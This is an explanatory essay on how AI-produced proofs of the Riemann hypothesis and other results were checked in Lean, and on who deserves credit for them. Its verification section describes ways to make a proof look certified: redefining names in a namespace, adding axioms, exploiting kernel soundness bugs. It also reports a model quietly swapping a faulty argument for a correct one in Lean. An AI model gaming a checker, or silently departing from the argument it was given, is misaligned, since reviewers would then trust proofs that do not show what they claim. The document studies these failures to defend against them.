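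In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador tried to measure the proof's breadth by having a program sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29 percent of its links joined steps in different fields. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that the sorting was automatic. The count also depends on how much background theory each Lean proof had to include, and the Riemann proof had to include a great deal. He adds that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics.

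### What nobody yet understands

According to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof on 23 November. The gap in understanding is in the first of the three steps. Analysts can follow the other two, and programs have checked them separately with the limit on the primes as an assumption. No written account fully explains why the limit holds.

The most ambitious attempt so far is *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a working draft that treats only the zeta function, in the language of classical number theory. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote it with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The first version, dated the day after Alpöge's announcement, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and then reduces that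 inequality to thirteen hypotheses. It proves none of them outright, although it works through the simplest case of the construction in full.

The Lean code contains a proof of the inequality, so the thirteen hypotheses do not make the theorem doubtful. People still have to learn to prove those hypotheses in their own terms, and even then they might not know which ingredients are essential. Alpöge suspects that he built many strange and inefficient choices into the argument, and he expects much shorter versions. It is also unclear whether the chain of √X lifts is the real idea or an awkward substitute for something simpler.

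*The Riemann Handbook*, by a programmer called tamnd, is another attempt to rewrite a Lean proof of the hypothesis as ordinary mathematics. Tao ranked the proof as the least digested of the three results that Alpöge and his collaborators released that day; the other two were on fluids. He saw one advantage over many AI proofs, which is that mathematicians can ask a human author questions about it.

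### 17 million lines and no paper

Alpöge and Claude produced a written version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2. Alpöge thought it would be wrong to publish such a document and released only the Lean code.

The code is hardly easier to read. Maier reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments to explain them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue of Erdős problems, said the 250,000 pages surprised him more than the claim did.

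Much of the length comes from formalizing earlier theorems that a normal paper would cite, even if their proofs fill hundreds of pages. Alpöge and Claude formalized everything their argument needed that Mathlib lacked, including large parts of modern number theory. For its extension, Axiom Math instead cites three deep results from the literature and formalizes only the steps from them to the new theorems. This keeps the paper manageable, but readers also have to trust the cited proofs.

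The length was also partly due to haste. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted *grh-lean*, a rewriting that proves exactly the same theorems. According to Rubinstein, it has about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one. After five days of work, even the readable edition was more than 50 times shorter than the original code. Both editions are shorter than the 600,000 lines for the unforced Navier–Stokes result. A proof of this size is still too long for casual reading, but a group of specialists could reasonably divide it among themselves.

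Releasing a proof in this state offended some mathematicians. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford University, told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to publish a proof he did not fully understand. The number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) and asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He thought Conrad had in mind a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. He compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing a proof and takes it off the shelf for everyone to read, though he later agreed with a reader that the comparison made Alpöge sound too passive.

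Calegari has the stronger argument. Withholding the code would have delayed efforts to understand it, and Alpöge said openly how little of it he had mastered. Conrad was also angry because he had spent months reading another proof of the same hypothesis.

### Alessandro Masullo's draft

About an hour after Tao wrote about Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted a draft by Alessandro Masullo called *The Music of the Primes*. Vakil is a professor at Stanford and president of the American Mathematical Society. In the draft, which is about 940 pages long, Masullo claims to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Vakil described it as "all human, with no AI". Conrad had commented on it extensively, and Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far. They had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text before announcing anything.

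Masullo told reporters that the draft reflected 12 years of work, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026). He was Conrad's doctoral student and graduated in 2019. Calegari recalls rumours from around 2017 that Masullo was claiming to have proved this hypothesis and several other central conjectures of number theory, including the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem. What Calegari heard then made him doubt that anything would come of these claims, but he has never met Masullo and advises readers to treat his impression with great caution.

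About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in it with the help of various AI models. These reports are weaker evidence against the draft than they may seem. Calegari received several such analyses and did not take them at face value, because ChatGPT often treats easily fixed errors as serious. An author would also expect to make corrections during a year of editing a 940-page draft.

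Conrad's own assessment carries more weight. Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post that relays a report in Scientific American, quotes him as saying the manuscript was "undergoing major revision". Until the revision was finished, experts could not judge whether the method worked. He said the news about Alpöge had left Masullo and Vakil with two bad options, to publish too early or to watch an AI company take the credit first. No further public news of the draft seems to have appeared by early December, so it remains an unfinished claim.

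The theorem Masullo set out to prove is now known to be true, but his argument may still be wrong. If he can repair it, mathematicians will have a second proof, by a completely different method, from an author who can explain it. Calegari wrote that Masullo would deserve praise for a repaired proof, or even for ideas that only led someone else to a new one.

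## How a proof that nobody has read is checked

Nobody has read all 17 million lines of Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day. They worked through four questions from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had published on his blog, Xena, eight days before the proof's release. Buzzard argues that Lean code is good evidence, but that somebody has to test it first if an AI system wrote it. He was writing both for readers who thought that any paper with Lean code must be correct and for readers who thought that recent faults in Lean had made its checks nearly worthless.

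Lean users had wanted such tests for some time. In a December 2025 discussion in the Lean forum's Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute said that Elliot Glazer wanted a separate file for every open problem. Anyone could then show a would-be solver that their code failed to compile, changed the statement or relied on extra assumptions.

### Does the formal statement match the conjecture?

According to the twin prime conjecture, there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. Here is an invented attempt to state it in Lean, where ∣ means "divides" and ∨ means "or":

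```
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
    1 < p ∧ ∃ d, d ∣ p ∧ (d = 1 ∨ d = p)

theorem twin_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime (p + 2)
```

The theorem looks right, but the definition above it is wrong. It should require every divisor of p to be 1 or p, but the ∃ requires this of only one divisor. Since 1 divides everything, all numbers above 1 count as prime, including 9 and 100. The theorem therefore means only that there are arbitrarily large numbers, and Lean's kernel would rightly accept a one-line proof that takes p = n + 2.

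Buzzard's own example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so a version written for all of them is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

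A statement is harder to check when Mathlib contains fewer of the definitions it needs. In November 2026 a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. Axiom Math had formalized the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions were crucial to its statement, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom Math's code proved it, presumably because a wrong list of groups would have made the theorem false.

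He also looked at the papers that OpenAI released in October. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who treats every paper with Lean code as verified will be wrong in about 13 percent of cases.

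Kernels cannot catch misleading definitions or types. For *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, a pseudonymous author, Sonny, wrote seven tiny Lean files to test which checks would catch which tricks. Three files with misleading definitions or types passed every automated kernel check, and only someone who read the definitions could find the problem. The same kind of error appeared outside a demonstration in May 2025, when González (2025) announced in *MENTA v6* a full Lean formalization of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Within five minutes, another forum member pointed to a comment in the code that labelled its zeta function a stub, or placeholder.

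Mathlib already had a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge did not have to write his own. Sutherland (2026) reproduces it in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The statement requires every zero except the trivial zeros to have real part 1/2, and it also excludes s = 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there that the statement has to exclude.

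Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described it about 20 months before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's argument. The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about primes, and a faulty definition of the functions involved would have made that difficult.

### Does the code compile?

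Lean checks a proof only when somebody runs it. The following invented line looks complete:

```
theorem ninety_one_is_prime : Nat.Prime 91 := by norm_num
```

The command `norm_num` does routine arithmetic, and the line would be a valid proof if it used 97 instead of 91. But 91 is 7 × 13, so it isn't prime, and Lean reports an error. Someone who reads the file without running Lean has to spot the mistake themselves.

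In another discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, in January 2026, Buzzard recalled a real case in which a man once associated with DeepMind had claimed progress on the Navier–Stokes problem. Buzzard considered the matter settled on the first day, when the man posted Lean code as evidence and it did not compile.

Compiling a very large proof takes a powerful computer. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked Buzzard to look at it. He put the code in a sandbox, because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles and could in theory delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

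Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof without an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of its release. By the following afternoon, according to the Lean community blog, dozens of people had done the same and had produced identical export files. They could therefore divide up the remaining checks and be certain they were all testing the same proof.

### Does the code prove that statement?

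A correct statement in Mathlib is no help if the theorem in the new code is about something else:

```
namespace Attempt
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := True
theorem main : RiemannHypothesis := trivial
end Attempt
```

A namespace is a section of code in which a programmer can give new meanings to names used elsewhere. In this invented one, `RiemannHypothesis` refers to `True`, a statement that holds automatically, instead of Mathlib's definition. The file compiles, and its third line looks like a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A dishonest author could also declare the hypothesis as an axiom and cite that axiom as the proof. Lean permits new axioms because mathematicians sometimes want to explore what follows from an assumption.

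Both tricks are easy to spot in four lines of code but not in 175,187 files, so Lean users rely on comparison tools. Someone writes a short "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem, with a marker in place of the proof. The tool then checks that the theorem in the submitted code has the same statement, including the definitions it depends on, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

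For the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote a challenge with five statements, including the version of the hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions. Two independent tools, comparator and a mode of the checker con-leche, confirmed that the code proved the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib. Sutherland's con-leche run confirmed all five statements. Sutherland also found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. To rule out a doctored library, he compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 files from other libraries with the official copies, and they matched byte for byte.

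### Does the proof exploit a fault in the checker?

Suppose a kernel stored numbers in 64 binary digits and dropped whatever did not fit. It would calculate 2^64 as 0, and this would be enough to "prove" the Riemann hypothesis:

```
2^64 = 0              accepted because of the fault
1 = 0                 divide both sides by 2^64
Re(s) − 1/2 = 0       multiply both sides by Re(s) − 1/2
```

A soundness fault lets a kernel accept a false statement. Such a fault is serious even if it affects only expressions that nobody normally writes, because one false equation is enough to derive any statement. One could use it to prove, for example, that every complex number has real part 1/2, including every zero of the zeta function.

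Like any program, Lean's kernel has bugs. Breitner reports that for years people found very few that mattered, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on 22 July, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records. Someone could exploit the bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect people who used comparator.

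A worse fault came to light three days later, when Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the code used a complicated kind of definition, and the kernel failed to check one of its ingredients. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after his report. *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), the notes for the corrected version, warned that the trick worked even through comparator.

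The usual precaution is to run a second checker written by someone else, because two programs are unlikely to share a bug. This helps only if the second checker is up to date and its code is independent. Kumar's code also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker, by exploiting an unrelated bug that made nanoda accept the expression the official kernel never inspected. A fix for nanoda already existed, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the kernel's code.

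Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI system specialised in security to find more mistakes in the kernel, all of which nanoda caught. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists five definite soundness faults, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Two of these could mislead people who used comparator without an outside checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports that the next release fixed three more faults that AI systems had helped to find.

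Lean also had a fault outside the kernel's logic. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a mistake in how Lean cuts up strings of text, which the company exploited to make a nonsensical proof of Fermat's theorem look checked. The fault was in all stable versions up to and including 4.33.1, which Alpöge's code uses, so an error-free build could not by itself have shown that the proof was valid.

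Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, said of the Collatz affair, "This is going to keep happening," according to Openwall (2026), a site that carries security notices. Breitner is less worried about AI systems cheating on their own initiative. By December he had not seen an agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless somebody had asked it to. Buzzard still searched Anthropic's Fermat proof for signs of cheating. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and it returned about 100 of the 13.4 million lines. Those lines were a sensible place to look, because the kernel bugs of July could be reached only through code that manipulates Lean itself.

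For the Riemann proof, the communities removed that kind of code altogether by exporting the proof. The export is a 61.6-gigabyte file that lists every definition and proof in elementary form. Nothing in it can run, so a checker only has to read it. Sutherland's page, last updated at 22:05 UTC on 20 November, records these results:

| Program | Material checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker, which reruns the official kernel | All 175,187 compiled files | No rejections |
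| nanoda | Full export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Full export, with 1,468,418 declarations | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | All 175,187 compiled files | Passed, five of them after he raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Full export | Declined, because they did not support one type definition in the proof |

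The two older programs in the last row neither accepted nor rejected the proof. The official kernel was still checking the export when Sutherland updated his page, but it had accepted the proof by the time of the communities' statement the next day. By then, con-ron, presumably in a newer version, and several checkers that outsiders had written in other programming languages had also accepted it.

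Sutherland ran his tests with Claude Code, and Claude had also written con-leche, so Anthropic's model arguably helped to check its own work. However, Chris Bailey wrote the checker nanoda, and Mario Carneiro wrote the checker lean4lean. Sutherland published his logs and the files, and anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche check in under four minutes.

### How a checker can have its own proof

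Running many checkers makes a shared mistake unlikely but cannot rule it out. Joachim Breitner, who works for the organisation that develops Lean, wanted a checker that had been mathematically proved never to accept a false statement.

A proof that Lean's checker is sound needs a definition of truth that does not depend on Lean. The usual approach is to interpret Lean in set theory, where each type becomes a set and each expression of that type becomes a member of the set. Lean treats a statement as a type whose members are its proofs, so a contradiction corresponds to the empty set. If every step the checker can take preserves membership, then any proof it accepts corresponds to a member of the statement's set, and it can never accept a proof of a contradiction because the empty set has no members.

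On 30 July Breitner started work with Claude on a program to write out this set-theoretic justification for each step of each proof. It could handle a good part of Mathlib, but the bookkeeping made it too slow. Con-leche instead has one general proof that covers every input. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

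The guarantee still depends on several assumptions:

- **Set theory is consistent.** Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates set theory into a type theory of Lean's kind, and a version of that type theory back into set theory. The return translation needs some infinite sets larger than the standard axioms provide. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.
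- **The official kernel checked con-leche's proof correctly.** This is somewhat circular. But a fault would have to have let through a false theorem about con-leche, which is a much narrower risk than a fault anywhere in the millions of proofs that people check with it.
- **The compiler and runtime work.** The proof is about con-leche's source code, and other software turns this into a program that a computer can run.

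Con-ron addresses the last of these. Breitner had an AI system translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. Rust's compiler is very unlikely to share a bug with Lean's. Since October, Lean has shipped with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and one command runs them all. A person must also read the soundness theorem to check that it means what Breitner intended, as with any other formal statement.

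### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

A Lean proof often comes with a paper, and readers may assume that Lean has checked the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, object to this with a small example. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof based on the wrong factorization and asked for the same argument in Lean:

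```
in the proof they supplied:   (x − 1)(x + 1)²
correct:                      (x − 1)²(x + 1)
```

At x = 0 the first expression is −1, while the polynomial is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, so Lean certified the theorem even though the written proof was still wrong. An AI system that has to produce code that compiles has a strong incentive to repair or replace a faulty argument, because Lean checks only whether the code proves the theorem.

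They found two such differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September. One is in Lemma 8.6, where the paper bounds the first m derivatives of one function using the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem uses the first m + 5. Both arguments add up infinitely many terms, and each extra derivative makes the terms shrink faster. The paper uses terms that shrink like an inverse third power, while the Lean proof uses an inverse fourth power and so needs one more derivative.

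The other difference is in a proof that two solutions of the equations must coincide. The paper bounds the effect of pressure using one measure of the difference between the two flows. The Lean bound also involves how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and comes from a different chain of inequalities. The paper's bound does not follow directly from it.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. The discrepancy in Lemma 8.6 also seems harmless for the theorem, since the functions involved are smooth and so have a fifth derivative as well as a fourth. But a mathematician who used the lemma for another purpose would be relying on a written argument that Lean has not checked, so for that use the paper needs ordinary refereeing.

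OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. In its repository, it promises formalizations of the papers' "results", which need not include every intermediate step. That wording answers a charge of misrepresentation, but someone still needs to read the written proof carefully. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which no algorithm can solve. Their theorem rules out a method that works for every text, but people can still compare a particular paper with its code, as the three did. GPT-6 Astra, asked to look for discrepancies in these two passages, took just over three minutes for each.

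The objection does not apply to Alpöge's release because, as Maier notes, there is no paper. The Lean code is the proof, so there is no written argument that readers might trust just because the code was checked. But the problem will arise when people try to explain the code in prose. A draft such as Michael Rubinstein's may start from a correct Lean proof and still introduce mistakes that the November checks would not reveal.

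### What the checks certify

The checks certify that five exactly stated theorems follow from Lean's three standard axioms. Anyone who doubts the Riemann hypothesis now would have to suppose that set theory is inconsistent, that the experts misread a short definition, or that several checkers all failed on the same proof.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, accepts theorems that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he writes that he does not know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He is right that most mathematicians will trust the checks without running them. But they already trust referees whose work they can't repeat, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat these checks.

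Friedman's standard requires that a person can understand why the theorem is true, and even repeated checks do not provide that explanation. Lean's kernel checks a routine lemma in the same way as the step that contains the new idea, and the export file does not record whether Alpöge or Claude thought of that idea.

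## How much of each result was the machine's work, and who gets the credit

To work out who thought of what, people have to rely on prompts, transcripts and the participants' own accounts. For most of the famous results, only some of this material is public. Here is what it shows for seven cases:

| Case | Who chose the problem | Where the strategy came from | Human guidance | Who or what checked the proof | Who can explain it |
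|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbins conjecture, 1996 | McCune | Winker's reduction, then EQP's search | Search settings for one eight-day run | Two other programs, and people | Anyone who can follow 15 lines of algebra |
| Erdős Problem 728, January 2026 | Barreto and Price | GPT-5.2 Pro, close to Pomerance's methods | Prompts that played down the difficulty | Lean | Number theorists |
| Unit distance, May | OpenAI, in a batch of Erdős problems | The model | One prompt, from another AI system | Specialists, by reading it | Specialists, within days |
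| Navier–Stokes with a force, September | OpenAI, after a rumour | The agents, close to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme | 88 hours in which people regrouped agents and passed on results | Lean | Specialists, after weeks of work |
| OpenAI's release, October | OpenAI, from about 4,000 problems | The model | Mostly one prompt per result | Lean, for under half the results at first | Almost nobody, for most papers |
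| Navier–Stokes without a force, November | Alpöge and Buckmaster | A route that experts expected to work | Two experts, with Claude's help throughout | Lean, apart from an unpublished numerical file | Specialists, in outline |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Alpöge | Alpöge's setting and Claude's chain of theta lifts | About six weeks, on Alpöge's timeline | Several independent Lean checkers | Nobody yet, in full |

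Heavy human involvement in a proof evidently doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. Alpöge steered the Riemann proof for weeks, but specialists understood the unit distance disproof far sooner, even though it came from a single prompt. The length of a proof probably matters more than how much people were involved in producing it.

People chose the problem in every case, but a model can help with that too. Dave Anderson, a professor at Ohio State University, asked Claude which three problems on a public list in algebraic combinatorics were best suited to an unattended attempt. As he recounts in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (2026), he ran Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on three of the listed problems, with prompts "completely devoid of mathematical content", mostly variations on "Keep going!" The models produced solutions to two of the problems in a couple of hours, along with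 claimed progress on the third. Anderson had not checked the solutions, so they are weak evidence of what the models can do. They are better evidence of how little he contributed, since he puts his intellectual effort on a par with setting up the web pages that hold the papers.

Anthropic obtained its August partial result on the zeros of the zeta function in a similar way. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. According to Anthropic, Claude began by trying 650 ideas, and the work took two sessions and 31 million output tokens. Three months later, Alpöge and Claude divided the work on the same hypothesis quite differently.

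### Two scales, and where they disagree

In early 2026, the Google DeepMind team behind Aletheia, the agent that attempted 700 Erdős problems, proposed a way to grade mathematical results produced with AI. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) models the scheme on the official levels for self-driving cars, but rates autonomy with a letter and significance separately with a number, because a machine can do all the work on a trivial problem.

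| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | People produced the core mathematics, and the AI's part was minor, such as a literature search or a routine proof |
| C | People and AI both made essential contributions |
| A | AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention |
| 0 | Suitable for an Olympiad or as an exercise for doctoral students |
| 1 | New, but not enough for a research paper |
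| 2 | Publishable in a respectable research journal |
| 3 | A major advance, at the level of the five leading general journals |
| 4 | A landmark of generational importance, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

The team graded its own results first. Aletheia's solution to Erdős Problem 1051 got A1, and three others got A0. The highest grade for autonomous work was A2, for a paper on eigenweights, constants that arise in arithmetic geometry. A person asked three questions, and Aletheia answered each correctly with techniques from a field unfamiliar to the mathematicians who raised the problem.

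Feng and colleagues also want papers to carry an "interaction card" that lists who did what and links to the raw prompts and answers. One of their examples is a paper about independent sets, which are sets of points in a network with no two of them linked. In simplified form, its card reads:

| Step | Done by |
|---|---|
| Ask for a proof of an inequality about independent sets | People |
| Prove it | Gemini 3 Deep Think |
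| Ask for a harder extension | People |
| Outline a proof, with the crucial ideas | Aletheia |
| Work out the details and find simpler proofs | People |

They grade this paper C2. The machine supplied the plan and people carried it out, the reverse of the usual arrangement. A card for the unit distance conjecture would need only two lines, one for the prompt and one for the answer. Nobody outside Anthropic could write a reliable card for the Riemann proof, because so little of the collaboration is public.

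VibeMathed, a public list of AI results that had 510 entries in August 2026, sorts results into three tiers. A result is "AI-discovered" if the model produced the central proof or object and people checked it and wrote it up. It is "AI co-developed" if the model supplied essential steps in a proof that people led. "AI-assisted" covers help that mattered but was secondary, such as building a search program. The list leaves out papers where AI only proofread the text or drew the figures.

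VibeMathed scores significance separately, from 0 to 100, by how much mathematicians cared about the problem before anyone solved it. The elegance of the solution and the publicity it receives do not affect the score. The Riemann hypothesis scores 100 and a typical Erdős problem scores 10.

In the following table the scores are VibeMathed's own, and the other placements apply the published definitions to the three best-known results:

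| Result | Aletheia scale | VibeMathed tier | VibeMathed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | A3 | AI-discovered | 40 |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | A or C, 3 or 4 | AI-discovered | 85–90 |
| Riemann hypothesis | C4 | AI-discovered or co-developed | 100 |

When Feng and colleagues published their scale, they knew of no autonomous result that came close to level 3. The unit distance disproof reached level 3 in May, if Timothy Gowers was right that it belonged in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the five journals they name. VibeMathed scores the same problem 40, below the cycle double cover conjecture at 55 and the Jacobian conjecture at 65. Problems in that range are well known in one research community but almost unknown outside it.

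Navier–Stokes is hard to classify. OpenAI's account contains no mathematical idea from a person, which suggests an A, but an A requires that no human intervention was essential, and OpenAI's staff managed the agents closely. The definitions leave open whether organising the work counts. In some sciences, a professor who managed a team of students this way would be an author, but in mathematics the professor might only be thanked.

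VibeMathed scores only the problem, so OpenAI's need for an outside force doesn't affect the score. On the Aletheia scale, experts judge the result itself, and those who think the most important question was still open in September could reasonably rate it below 4.

The work on the Riemann hypothesis could fit either of VibeMathed's top two tiers. Alpöge led it, which suggests "co-developed", but he gives Claude most of the credit for the last stretch, and a result is "AI-discovered" if a model produced most of the central proof. The Aletheia scale avoids this problem because it is coarse, with a C rating that covers both Alpöge's months of preparation and the few exchanges behind the paper on independent sets.

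*The Agentic Researcher*, a guide published in March 2026, draws the lines elsewhere. At its top level, "AI as Research Associate", the researcher provides a research plan and an idea or well-posed question, and the agent then works on its own for hours or days. Alpöge's collaboration roughly fits this level. Within two months of the guide's publication, the unit distance result had exceeded it, because the prompt contained no plan.

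*Mathematics* (2025) sets a stricter test, requiring a discovery by AI to be automatic, interpretable and non-trivial. "Automatic" means people may not choose the data, the literature or the algorithm. The unit distance result comes close, though people chose the collection of problems. The Riemann proof was not automatic, and so far it is barely interpretable.

As late as April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) found no generally accepted case of an AI making a discovery on its own, outside narrow domains where it searches a predetermined space. The paper also considers systems with greater autonomy. One would pursue its own questions, which people might find dull. Another, "MathZero", would be given only the foundations of mathematics and have to rediscover the rest. None of the seven cases comes close to either.

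### The decisive idea

Perhaps the simplest rule is that the machine solved the problem if it supplied the decisive idea, no matter who typed the prompt. This works well for the unit distance conjecture, where the model found the idea of keeping the primes fixed while the degree of the number system grows. It also works for the August result on the zeta function. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one.

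Feng and colleagues grade a paper H if talking to an AI merely led people to an idea of their own, even if they would never have done the research without it. By that standard, the disproof of the sum-product conjecture was human work, although OpenAI's counterexample inspired it. The same standard should apply when people's work inspires a machine, so the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa would not reduce the machine's share of the September Navier–Stokes proof. Many mathematicians would find that unfair to the two men, and they could equally object to the rule for AI.

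In the Riemann case, nobody can yet apply the rule with confidence. Alpöge decided to look for an analogue of Stepanov's method, and Claude proposed the very long chain of theta lifts, but we can't tell which idea was decisive until we know what the proof could do without. Claude's suggestion will look decisive if every later proof keeps the long chain, but unnecessary if someone finds a short proof that needs only a few lifts.

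### A tool in expert hands

A more conservative position is that a model is a tool, and that a tool guided by an expert deserves at most a share of the credit. Alpöge's announcement, quoted in Yates's *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), is worded in this spirit: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis."

There is some evidence that Alpöge's guidance mattered. Claude worked on the hypothesis in August and OpenAI's agents worked on all the open prize problems in September, but neither produced a proof. The models may have improved by November, which weakens the comparison. Still, the full proof came when an expert who had prepared for the problem since his student days chose the setting.

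The position fails where no expert guided the AI. Another AI system wrote the unit distance prompt, Sumner is not a mathematician, and Anderson deliberately kept his expertise out of his prompts. One could credit the engineers who built the models, but only for their engineering.

A better argument for keeping people's names on papers is that someone has to answer for what is in the papers. Feng and colleagues had human authors write the final version of every paper, including the one on eigenweights, whose mathematics came entirely from Aletheia. They argue that an author is accountable for the whole text, including fair attribution of earlier work, which no proof assistant checks. This is a good reason to require a human author, but it doesn't mean that the author discovered the result.

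Self-reported credit is unreliable because it can overstate or understate AI's part. AI companies have a motive to exaggerate what their models did. Feng and colleagues point out that mathematicians can have the same motive, because a paper attracts more attention if AI seems to have played a large part in it. People can also leave the AI out. Litt (2026) reports in *The End of Mathematics* that three groups proved Feige's 1/e conjecture almost simultaneously, with very similar proofs, and that two of them disclosed that AI had found the result.

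Litt also notes that an internal OpenAI model replicated the Jacobian counterexample after Alpöge posted it, and that Anthropic has replicated many of OpenAI's results. He thinks such work is worth little more to mathematics than the cost of the tokens. If several groups can get the same proof from their models within days, nobody deserves much credit for having prompted one of them.

### Understanding as part of the solution

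Four days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argued in *After Math* (2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, that AI had produced an answer to the problem but perhaps not a solution. They compared that answer to 42, which a computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* gives as the answer to life, the universe and everything.

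They distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof, such as a Lean proof, is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check without understanding them. An intelligible proof conveys ideas that mathematicians can grasp, explain to one another, connect with what they know and use again. In the past, nobody could build an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true, so the two came together. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, and they hold that a real solution must be both.

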